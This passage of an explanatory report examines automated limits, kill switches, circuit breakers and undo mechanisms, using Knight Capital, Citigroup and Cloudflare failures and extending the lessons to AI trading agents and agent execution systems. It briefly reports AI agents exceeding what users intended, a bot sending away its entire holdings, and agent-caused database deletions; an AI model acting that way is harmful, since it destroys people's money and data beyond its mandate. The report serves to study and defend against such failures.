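This assumes a constant pace, and the volume figures suggest the pace was slower at the start. But even growing at a hundredth of the average rate, Knight's position would have passed the limit after 81 seconds, before the exchange reportedly made its first call.

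The exact size of the limit also matters less than one might expect. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, and a hard stop at $2 million might well have interrupted legitimate trading from time to time. Knight could have allowed itself fifty times as much and still have avoided nearly all of the damage:

| What stops the orders | Time after the opening | Gross position | Loss, at the actual 6.9% of the position |
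|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| Automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| A person who disconnects SMARS at 9:35 | 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| Actual events | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The first three rows are again based on a constant pace, and they leave out orders already on their way to an exchange when the limit takes effect. The losses they show are probably too high, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. A person with authority to disconnect the router on the first phone call would have saved Knight most of the money, but the firm would still have had a serious loss of $51 million.

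### Watching and blocking

Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and could not stop orders. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember that the 33 Account was supposed to stay under $2 million. In busy periods its figures were late and inaccurate. On 1 August the staff could see that something was wrong, but because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

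The SEC had described this danger two and a half years earlier in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), its proposal for the rule that Knight later violated. In its example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the problem, the algorithm will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A check that blocks orders before they leave the broker could stop all of them.

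Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so the speed in the example was realistic. But the example was optimistic because it counted only the delay before somebody detects the problem. Knight took minutes to detect its problem and most of an hour to stop it. The proposal also mentions a real case that was closer to Knight's. In 2009 an exchange sent the broker Southwest Securities warnings during the day that a client firm had far exceeded its credit limits, but the client kept trading until the day ended. Southwest reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million as a result.

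Knight had several checks that could block customers' orders as they entered the firm's systems, but these didn't stop the 212 orders because nothing was wrong with them. SMARS also limited how far the price of a child order could depart from the market price, but this check didn't cover orders that, like the 212, arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit, but Knight had put no automatic stop where SMARS sent its orders to the market.

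The SEC suggests placing a control there to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. In the example of the customer who wants 1,000 shares, a separate program would add up the shares already bought and those in child orders still waiting for a seller, and block any new child order that would take the total above 1,000. Power Peg's own counter had once done much the same job, but it was part of the router's code, so programmers could disable it by accident while working on something else. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, also notes that nothing outside Knight's trading logic stopped the orders.

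Staff at Knight and at the exchange were watching throughout, but no person or program checked the router's orders before they reached the market. Every child order went out while staff were still working out what was happening, and they could shorten the accident only by finding the right way to stop it. More screens or more staff might have saved some minutes, but a check on orders before they reached the market would have worked without anyone watching.

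Nobody could have approved the orders by hand at 1,500 trades a second. A person can also be the source of the error. The SEC's proposal describes a 2005 case in which a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow the resulting trade to be cancelled. A program that compared the order with the current share price would have rejected it.

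### A narrow response to an earlier accident

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The firm restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after its first trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It didn't consider whether other systems might send mistaken orders for other reasons. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls that year, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

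The SEC points out that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the accident. That would have been the easiest fix, but it would have caught only this particular mistake. A limit on the router's output works even if nobody foresaw the cause. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, much less than it had already lost because the limit was missing.

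### Language models that trade options

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examines 26 systems in which a language model trades *options*, contracts that give their buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Twenty-two of them can place orders, and 17 can do so without a mandatory human step for each order. Only three require a person to approve every order in every configuration. Another tool, schwab-mcp, has a human approval step, but users can turn it off with a startup option, as they can in Terraform with `-auto-approve`.

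Thirteen of the systems can lose an unlimited amount. This can happen when a system sells someone the right to buy a share at $50 without owning the share. If the price rises to $500, the seller must buy the share at $500 and hand it over for $50, and the price can keep rising without limit. Two broker products permit such losses even though the customer must approve each order. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* notes that approval limits how often the system acts, not how much a single order can lose. Knight had the opposite problem. Its trades were small, averaging about 100 shares, but there was no limit on their number. A pipeline that trades therefore needs limits on both the size of each order and the total.

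*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found no academic design for a language-model trader that described trading limits or a kill switch outside the model. Many of these designs have presumably never handled real money, so nobody may have lost money from the omission yet. But an instruction telling the model to trade cautiously would, like Power Peg's counter, be inside the component it was supposed to restrain.

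## Trading limits and circuit breakers required by law

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke, had applied for about a year when the firm's router malfunctioned. It sets out what US brokers must check before an order reaches the market, and it doesn't require a person to look at any order. When the SEC (2010) adopted the rule, it said that effective controls on financial risk in fast electronic markets "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis". People decide in advance which orders the software must refuse, and they answer to the regulator for that decision.

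The rule covers every broker that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue, whether it trades for customers or for itself.

### Orders a broker must block

The rule requires two kinds of financial check. One blocks orders that would take a customer past a credit threshold or the broker's own trading past a capital threshold. The other blocks orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or similarity to other orders.

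The thresholds apply to orders the broker has sent, even if they haven't been filled. One firm had asked the SEC to count only completed trades, which would have meant the software acted after a customer had exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a program can commit a lot of money very quickly. Some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so counting every order in full would overstate the risk. A broker may therefore discount open orders according to how many it expects to be filled, as long as it keeps checking that estimate.

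Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million and usually completes a quarter of its orders. If the broker counts each order at a quarter of its value, the customer can have $4 million of orders outstanding. On an ordinary day, about $1 million of those orders go through. But if prices fall sharply and every buy order goes through, the customer ends up with four times the permitted exposure.

The SEC gives an example of a mistaken order in which someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value would let the mistake through, but a price check would reject it. Duplicate orders are harder to identify, because a customer may want to place the same order twice. When firms raised this problem, the SEC told them to consider each customer's usual trading pattern.

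The rule only requires controls that are "reasonably designed" for the firm's business. The SEC set no figures for these limits because a broker for small investors needs different limits from a broker for high-speed traders.

### Who may change the limits

Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any check, known as "naked" access. Others accepted a customer's assurance that it had suitable controls. The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the limits, because the SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of its own limits would be policing itself. The broker can buy the software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits.

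The one exception is that if the customer is also a registered broker and knows the final investor better, it can take over certain checks on legal compliance. The broker with market access remains responsible for the credit, capital and error limits.

Several firms wanted exchanges to run some of the checks, since an exchange could treat all orders on its market alike. The SEC welcomed such checks as an addition but left brokers responsible. Each exchange sees only the orders sent to it, so it can't easily enforce a customer's total limit. The SEC allows a broker to divide a $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but the customer then can't transfer any unused amount from one exchange to another.

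At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work. Its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification. Certification makes a named person answerable for the limits, even though the chief executive doesn't see individual orders.

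### Limits that were too high to work

Because the rule gives no figures, a broker can set a limit that almost never blocks an order. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes such a limit. Merrill Lynch allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock, about 63 times the roughly 79,000 shares that traded on a typical day.

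The SEC found that Merrill Lynch's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two stocks, Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys, fell 99% and recovered within seconds. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million, at the time the largest penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the firm violated the requirement for the chief executive's certificate in 2013 and 2014.

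Some of the firm's trading strategies had a limit of 25 million shares an order, which it cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The firm presumably carried on trading with a limit 500 times smaller, which suggests that the old one had little to do with its needs. Traders notice a tight limit whenever it blocks a good order, but a loose one does no harm until there is an accident, so firms will probably loosen their limits over time unless somebody compares them with actual trading.

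### The European rules

The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. It requires similar controls from firms that use trading algorithms, and a technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, supplies the details:

- **Testing:** A firm must test an algorithm before using it and keep the tests separate from the live market. Once a year it must also check that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.
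- **Pre-trade limits:** Software must block or cancel orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and must limit how many messages the firm sends.
- **Real-time alerts:** The firm must monitor its trading as it happens, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event.
- **A kill function:** The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at every trading venue immediately.

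The standard also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat the same strategy. At that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's system, which ran in an endless loop, had no control of this kind.

A kill function protects less than an automatic limit because somebody has to decide to use it. It also can't reverse trades already made. The five-second alert is meant to shorten the delay, but it only helps if the person who receives it understands it and has the authority to act.

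### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Britain implemented these rules while it was in the EU and kept them after it left. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business made a typing error that tested several layers of controls. The Financial Conduct Authority gives the most detailed account in its *Final Notice* (2024), which explains its penalty against the firm.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket worth $444 billion.

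The trader then checked the size in only one field, which normally showed the basket's value. That field depended on an outside data feed that was unavailable, so the software used a default price of -1. It multiplied 58 million units by -1 and displayed -58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Some were for *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, but most were for *soft blocks*, which a trader can. One soft-block warning should have shown that the basket exceeded $100 million, but because of the missing data, it showed only that the software couldn't find the basket's value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final pop-up showed the remaining total as about $196 billion,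 and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Trader cancels at 9:10 | Nearly all the rest | $1.4 billion, already sold |

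Automatic checks stopped about 94% of a basket of shares that a Citigroup trader had entered for sale, but the remaining 6% was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader's choice of algorithm, rather than a safety control, was the main reason the damage wasn't much worse. The algorithm divided the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so as to avoid moving the price. It had been selling for less than 14 minutes when the trader cancelled the order. An algorithm designed to sell as fast as possible would have left far less time to cancel.

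The monitoring staff didn't stop the mistaken sale. The usual team had handed over to another desk because staff were on leave, and that desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team saw only eight of those alerts because its system filtered out the rest, and it sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the mistake independently at 9:07, when a risk screen showed that the firm had sold far too much.

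According to the FCA, a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. That limit was 69 times the size of the intended trade, so it would hardly have hindered the trader, but the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the error.

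Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup loosened this limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error, more than two years later. The FCA says the old setting would have suspended more of the orders. Loosening the limit may well have been right at the time, but the new setting should have had an expiry date.

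The design of any automatic gate also has to account for missing data. When Citigroup's software couldn't calculate the basket's value, it let the trader decide whether to continue. Vercel's classifier is more cautious and sends a change to a person for review if the model crashes. At Citigroup a person was already present, so the equivalent would have been to refuse the order until the data returned.

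The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined it a further £33.9 million, partly for breaching the PRA's rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### Pauses for one share and for the whole market

A broker's limits apply to its own orders. Exchanges also use *circuit breakers*, which stop everybody's trading when prices move too far. The United States has one system for individual shares, called *limit up-limit down*, and another for the whole market.

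If shares in a large company have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, they normally can't trade more than 5% either side of that price, which means below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues if buyers accept the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them in time. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and reopens it with an auction. The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares.

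The band follows the recent average price, so it limits sudden falls but not slow ones. If a $100 share steadily loses 4% every five minutes, it never reaches the edge of the band, yet it falls to about $85 after 20 minutes.

The market-wide system does catch slow falls, because it compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the thresholds would be:

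| Fall from the previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | The market closes for the day |

The first two thresholds don't apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close at 4:00.

### May 2010, August 2015 and March 2020

Both systems took their present form in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The market-wide breaker in force at the time required a fall of 10%, so it did not halt trading. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

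The report traced part of the crash to a fund company's program for selling $4.1 billion of index futures, which are contracts on the future level of a share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. As other traders rapidly passed these contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. This closed loop relied on a poor signal, because heavy trading didn't mean there were many willing buyers. Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the program caused.

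The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. This is good evidence that even a very short pause can help when programs are reacting to one another, though other things also changed in those seconds.

The new systems worked less well on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell steeply at the opening, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities. Most of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which normally trade close to the value of the shares they hold. That morning many funds traded far below that value. Dealers usually close such gaps by buying the fund and selling the shares, but this is risky when trading in either may be paused. The individual pauses probably made the funds harder to price, although each one followed the rules. The fall in the S&P 500 was too small to trigger a market-wide halt.

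In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index passed the 7% threshold on four days. It closed between 5% and 12% down on those days and never fell as far as 13% during trading. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped to calm the market. Its members knew the system well, but many had helped to run it, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the halts.

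### Whether a halt draws prices towards it

Some economists think a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt, which is called the *magnet effect*. Suppose an investor needs to sell before the end of the day and the index is down 6.5%. A halt at 7% may stop her from selling later, so she sells at once. If enough people do the same, they push the index's loss to 7% and trigger the halt.

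*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, analyzes circuit breakers using a mathematical model of investors who trade to share risk. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and the probability of a halt rises as the price approaches the threshold. Real markets contain frightened people and faulty programs, and a pause might help them more than it helps the model's rational investors.

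China's experience in January 2016 seems to support the model. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. It closed the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January within half an hour of the opening. The authorities then suspended it. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the breaker wasn't the only cause of the falls. But the thresholds were two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it quickly, before the second. The wider gaps in the US system, of six and seven points, reduce this pressure, and the working group's favourable verdict on March 2020 suggests the magnet effect is weak there.

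### Brokers that let AI assistants place orders

Broker limits and circuit breakers don't block an order for being unwise. If a customer spends all $5,000 in her account on shares in a failing company at the market price, the order passes the broker's checks because she can afford it, the price is correct and it isn't a duplicate. This matters more now that brokers let language models choose what to buy.

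In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that in late September Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers a built-in agent that needs no technical knowledge. Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock or to look for opportunities overnight. They can, but don't have to, limit how much the agent trades at a time and require it to ask before each transaction.

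More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for the earlier version, and by late September agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those were all trades by these accounts, each account would have averaged about 200 a day, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data.

Within a few months, Interactive Brokers stopped requiring human approval of every AI order. According to The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, the firm's first AI trading tool let Claude prepare orders, but the customer had to review each one. On 21 October 2026, the firm announced that eligible customers could let a connected AI submit orders without individual approval. The AI trades only within a section of the account that the customer has funded for this purpose. In one of the firm's examples, the customer tells it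 to reduce any holding above 10% of her portfolio to 8% every morning. An ordinary program could follow that rule, and the customer can easily check the result. Checking the result would be much harder if she told the AI to look for opportunities.

Other firms handle approval differently. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe* (2026) explains that customers of Public, another US broker, approve an agent before it starts, while Coinbase relies on limits on trade size and spending and compares its product to a gift card. The comparison is apt because a separate account limits the loss to what the customer put in, provided the agent can't borrow or sell options, though the agent can still lose all of it.

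Finder's *What happens to your money* describes an AI bot called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip in February 2026 but sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 according to the bot. Its developer had told it to "make no mistakes" but hadn't limited the size of each payment. The bot wasn't connected to a broker, but such a limit would have prevented most of the loss.

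The customer bears the loss from an agent's decisions at all the platforms Finder compared. US insurance for brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not bad investments. Robinhood states that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect, and Roberts reports that it compares using an agent to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison seems reasonable for a suggestion, but an agent can also place the order. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* quotes Robinhood's own risk warning that such trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

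### What regulators have said about AI traders

Under Rule 15c3-5, the broker that sends an order to an exchange must check it and is responsible for it, even if an AI wrote it. The broker must therefore apply its own limits even when a customer has set limits for her agent. But the rule mainly protects the broker and the market, and a customer can still lose her money through a series of valid orders.

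FINRA named AI agents as a new risk in a December 2025 report. According to The Decoder's summary, its concerns include agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. FINRA recommends that brokers track what agents do and decide where a person needs to be involved. Betancourt (2026) notes in *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance* that the report stresses human oversight throughout. This is compatible with the SEC's insistence on automated checks, since a person can supervise an agent's strategy without reading each order.

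On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about trading by AI agents and asked for answers by 31 July. The questions included when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. In October the SEC announced that it would examine financial firms' use of AI, but Corso (2026), in *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*, describes the aim as protecting against cyberattacks, not controlling orders placed by AI.

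The letter also raised the risk that agents trained on similar data will independently make the same trades. Suppose 150,000 customers each hold $2,000 of shares in one medium-sized company, and bad news leads all their agents to try to sell within a minute. The orders total $300 million, but each one can pass every check because it is small, correctly priced, and for shares the customer owns. If the customers use several brokers, no single broker sees the whole amount.

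Agents with different instructions would be less likely to act together, and some might buy because the price had fallen. But in the demonstration Roberts describes, customers chose among just three models from two companies. If the agents did sell together, the circuit breaker for individual shares would probably be the first control to take effect. It would pause trading for five minutes, giving buyers time to appear and any owners who were watching time to reconsider. The agents might reread the same news during the pause and still decide to sell.

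## How far an error spreads and whether it can be undone

A pipeline may be good at stopping a faulty process but bad at undoing its effects, or the reverse. A stock market circuit breaker, for example, can pause trading but does not reverse earlier sales. The *blast radius* of an error is everything one faulty execution can damage before it stops. *Reversibility* is whether people can restore the earlier state, and how much time and money that takes.

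An error that reaches few people can be harder to undo than one that reaches many. If an email sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address, very few people may see it, but nobody can take it back, whereas one edit repairs a misspelt headline on a popular website.

### A simple model of the loss

A rough formula covers both properties:

```
loss = rate of damage x time until the process stops
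     + cost of restoring what is recoverable
     + value of what is not
```

Suppose a company hosts 1,000 online shops, and its pipeline installs a faulty update on all of them. The update makes checkouts reject payments, which costs each shop $20 an hour. As it starts, it also deletes every unshipped order. Staff need three hours to stop it and spend $10,000 restoring orders from a backup. The backup is ten hours old, so it lacks the 5,000 newest orders, worth $6 each in profit. The following table shows what different safeguards would save, again with invented numbers:

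| Safeguard | Damage while running | Restoring | Permanently lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Update goes to ten shops first | $600 | $10,000 | $300 | $10,900 |
| Automatic stop after six minutes | $2,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 |
| Staff have rehearsed the restore | $60,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $94,000 |
| Hourly backups | $60,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $73,000 |
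| Deletions take effect after 48 hours | $60,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $61,000 |

Starting with ten shops helps most because it reduces both the rate of damage and the number of lost orders. Ten shops also produce fewer complaints, so staff might take longer to notice the error. But even if they took 30 hours, the total would rise to only $16,300.

Other accidents would give a different ranking. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so the company could hardly have stopped it sooner and instead needed a better way to restore its data. Time mattered much more at Knight Capital. In the New York Times, Popper (2012) put the firm's loss at $10 million a minute. Strictly, this was a cost of restoring, because Knight lost the money when it sold the shares it had bought by accident. But every extra minute gave Knight more to undo, so the terms of the formula aren't independent.

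### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model depends on a "feature file" that lists the traits to use in scoring. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and other software sent it to the whole network. At 288 files a day, there were too many to check by hand.

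In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change was meant to improve security, but it also gave the query access to a second set of tables, so the query began listing features more than once. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it allowed at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages.

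The first errors reached customers at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and people began investigating a minute later. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, also dates the first failures to about 11:30 and reports that a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services the company monitors were returning errors within minutes.

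Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, so at first the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the cluster it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. Staff stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a correct one in place worldwide by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

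Detection took three minutes and repair took three hours, even though the repair mainly meant restoring an old file. The error was easy to reverse once staff understood it, but it affected the entire network.

### Staged rollout and isolated cells

Cloudflare already had a safer procedure, called a *staged rollout*, for new versions of its software. It tried them on employees' traffic first and then on a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If the software detected an anomaly, it could restore the previous version without waiting for a person. The company valued being able to send configuration files to its network in seconds, and it didn't use staged rollouts for them. On 5 December a different configuration change caused a second outage, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications behind the network.

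Cloudflare (2026) has since extended staged rollout to configuration changes with a tool called Snapstone, which releases each change gradually, monitors its effects and reverses it if something goes wrong. If the November file had gone to 1% of the network for five minutes before software withdrew it, the damage would have equalled a three-second outage of the whole network.

A staged rollout only works if the monitoring can detect the failure. In November, customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software got a bot score of zero for every request but saw no error pages, and those who blocked suspected bots presumably turned away real visitors. If the first 1% had all been on that version, a monitor that counted only error pages would not have stopped the rollout. Staging also delays good changes. With six stages of five minutes each, a new feature file would take half an hour to reach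 everyone, and Cloudflare updates the file often because attackers change their tactics quickly.

Cloudflare's software now also keeps using the last good version of a file when a new one is bad. If there is no good version, Bot Management lets traffic through without a proper score, which admits some bots but keeps customers' sites online. A trading system would need the opposite default, as Citigroup's missing price data showed.

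Operators can also split a service into *cells*, isolated copies that each handle some of the customers, so that a crash in one leaves the others running. Cloudflare has divided Workers, its service for running customers' programs, this way and updates the cell for free customers first. Cells don't help if they all load the same bad file at once, so they work best with a staged rollout.

Cloudflare's own assessment is that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it. That is plausible given the design.

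### Restoring code without restoring data

Reverting a merge restores the program, but not the data the program changed. Suppose a shop merges a change that records prices in the wrong currency, and reverts it two hours later. New orders are correct, but 3,000 wrong ones remain in the database. Restoring last night's backup would remove them, along with every correct change since then. Somebody has to write a second program that finds the wrong orders and repairs only those.

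Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested whether a recovery program could undo an agent's edit to a small file after someone else had edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A program that compared versions of the file and removed only the agent's change succeeded in all four. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with its original state would have reported success.

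Three measures make recovery easier:

- **Delayed deletion** hides data at first and erases it only after a waiting period, such as Railway's 48 hours. It costs storage and protects only against deletion, so a program that overwrites good records with bad ones can still destroy them.
- **Independent backups** are copies that the executor's credentials can't delete. They are only as good as the last test of the restore procedure, and they miss whatever arrived after the last copy.
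- **Compensating actions** counteract an effect that nobody can erase, as a refund does for a payment. They often leave a cost behind, such as a cancellation fee.

In 1987, database researchers developed compensating actions into a procedure called the *saga pattern*. If a program books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It cancels them in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

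### What happened to Knight's trades

A stock exchange can cancel a trade, but the other party may have already relied on it. Suppose a fund sells 100 shares to Knight at $12 and spends the money. If the exchange cancels the sale after the price has fallen to $10, the fund gets back shares worth $1,000 and has to return the $1,200 it has already spent. Exchanges therefore cancel only trades that are "clearly erroneous" under their rules, and judge this mainly by the price.

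The rules for cancelling trades had become stricter two years before Knight's accident. After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier ones (SEC order, Federal Register, 2010). That September, the SEC approved changes that set clearer standards and reduced the exchanges' discretion (later notice, Federal Register, 2012).

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. NPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) quotes the exchange's cancellation notice, which applied to trades between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below that day's opening price. One of the six stocks, Wizzard Software, had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76.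 Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* gives its cut-off as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A purchase at $4.60 therefore stood, even though the same software fault could have caused it and a cancelled purchase at $4.70.

Most of Knight's trades were at fairly normal prices, so the rule didn't cover them. Knight asked the SEC for an exemption so it would have fewer mistaken trades to reverse, but the SEC refused, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he respected the decision but insisted that "by any definition this was an error". In the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012), he argued that there was no reason to endanger a firm because "some knucklehead" there had made a big mistake.

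Joyce was right that nobody had intended the trades, but a firm that could cancel any trade it called a mistake could wait to see whether the mistake made money before reporting it. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she later had no concrete plans to change them.

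Cancelling more trades would also shift the loss to somebody else. After a later fault in a Goldman Sachs trading system, options exchanges decided to cancel most of the mistaken trades. Themis Trading quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the cancellations could reduce Goldman's losses but hurt many of the firms on the other side of the trades.

### The cases compared

| Case | Time to harm | Time to detection | Means of undoing | What remained lost |
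|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reverted merge | Minutes after merging (12 on average at Intercom) | Minutes, or never for some faults | A second merge | Whatever the faulty code did to data and customers |
| DataTalks.Club's database | Immediate | The same night, when the site stopped loading | A copy at AWS that the owner couldn't see | About a day of service |
| PocketOS's database | Nine seconds | By the next morning | Railway's off-site backup, about two days later | Working time at PocketOS and its customers |
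| GPT-5's plate of sugar | As soon as the robots filled it | After the run | None, but staff could run another plate | About $13 of ingredients, a plate and machine time |
| Knight's trades | Less than a second | Minutes | Cancellation in six stocks, opposite trades in the rest | Over $460 million |
| Cloudflare's feature file | 23 minutes after the permissions change | Three minutes after the first errors | An earlier file | About three hours of normal service for many sites |

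The plate was the only case that was irreversible from the start, and it caused the smallest loss. Both databases were recovered because a hosting company had kept a copy the customer didn't know about, so their recovery depended partly on luck.

### Execution systems with built-in undo

Researchers have tried to build an undo function into the software that carries out a model's actions. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design, proposes that people judge an action's results instead of approving it beforehand. This requires either a way to undo the action or a limit on the damage it can do. The paper gives a pizza delivered to the wrong address as an example of a risk a user might tolerate, though the same user might not give a model access to her bank account.

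GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. It can hold a change open until the user confirms it, which makes undoing reliable but slows the database and may keep other users waiting. Or it can make the change immediately and have the language model write a second command that reverses it. The software tests both commands on a small imitation of the database before the user decides. The second method is faster, but it relies on the model for both the repair and a realistic test. Patil and colleagues describe the design but don't report how often its undo works.

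*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud systems without human help. Before each attempt, the software records the state of the system and calculates a severity score from alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is worse afterwards, an undo program reverses the commands from last to first. The software rejects or replaces commands that it can't reverse. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead.

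On 13 test problems, with GPT-4o as the model, the results were:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
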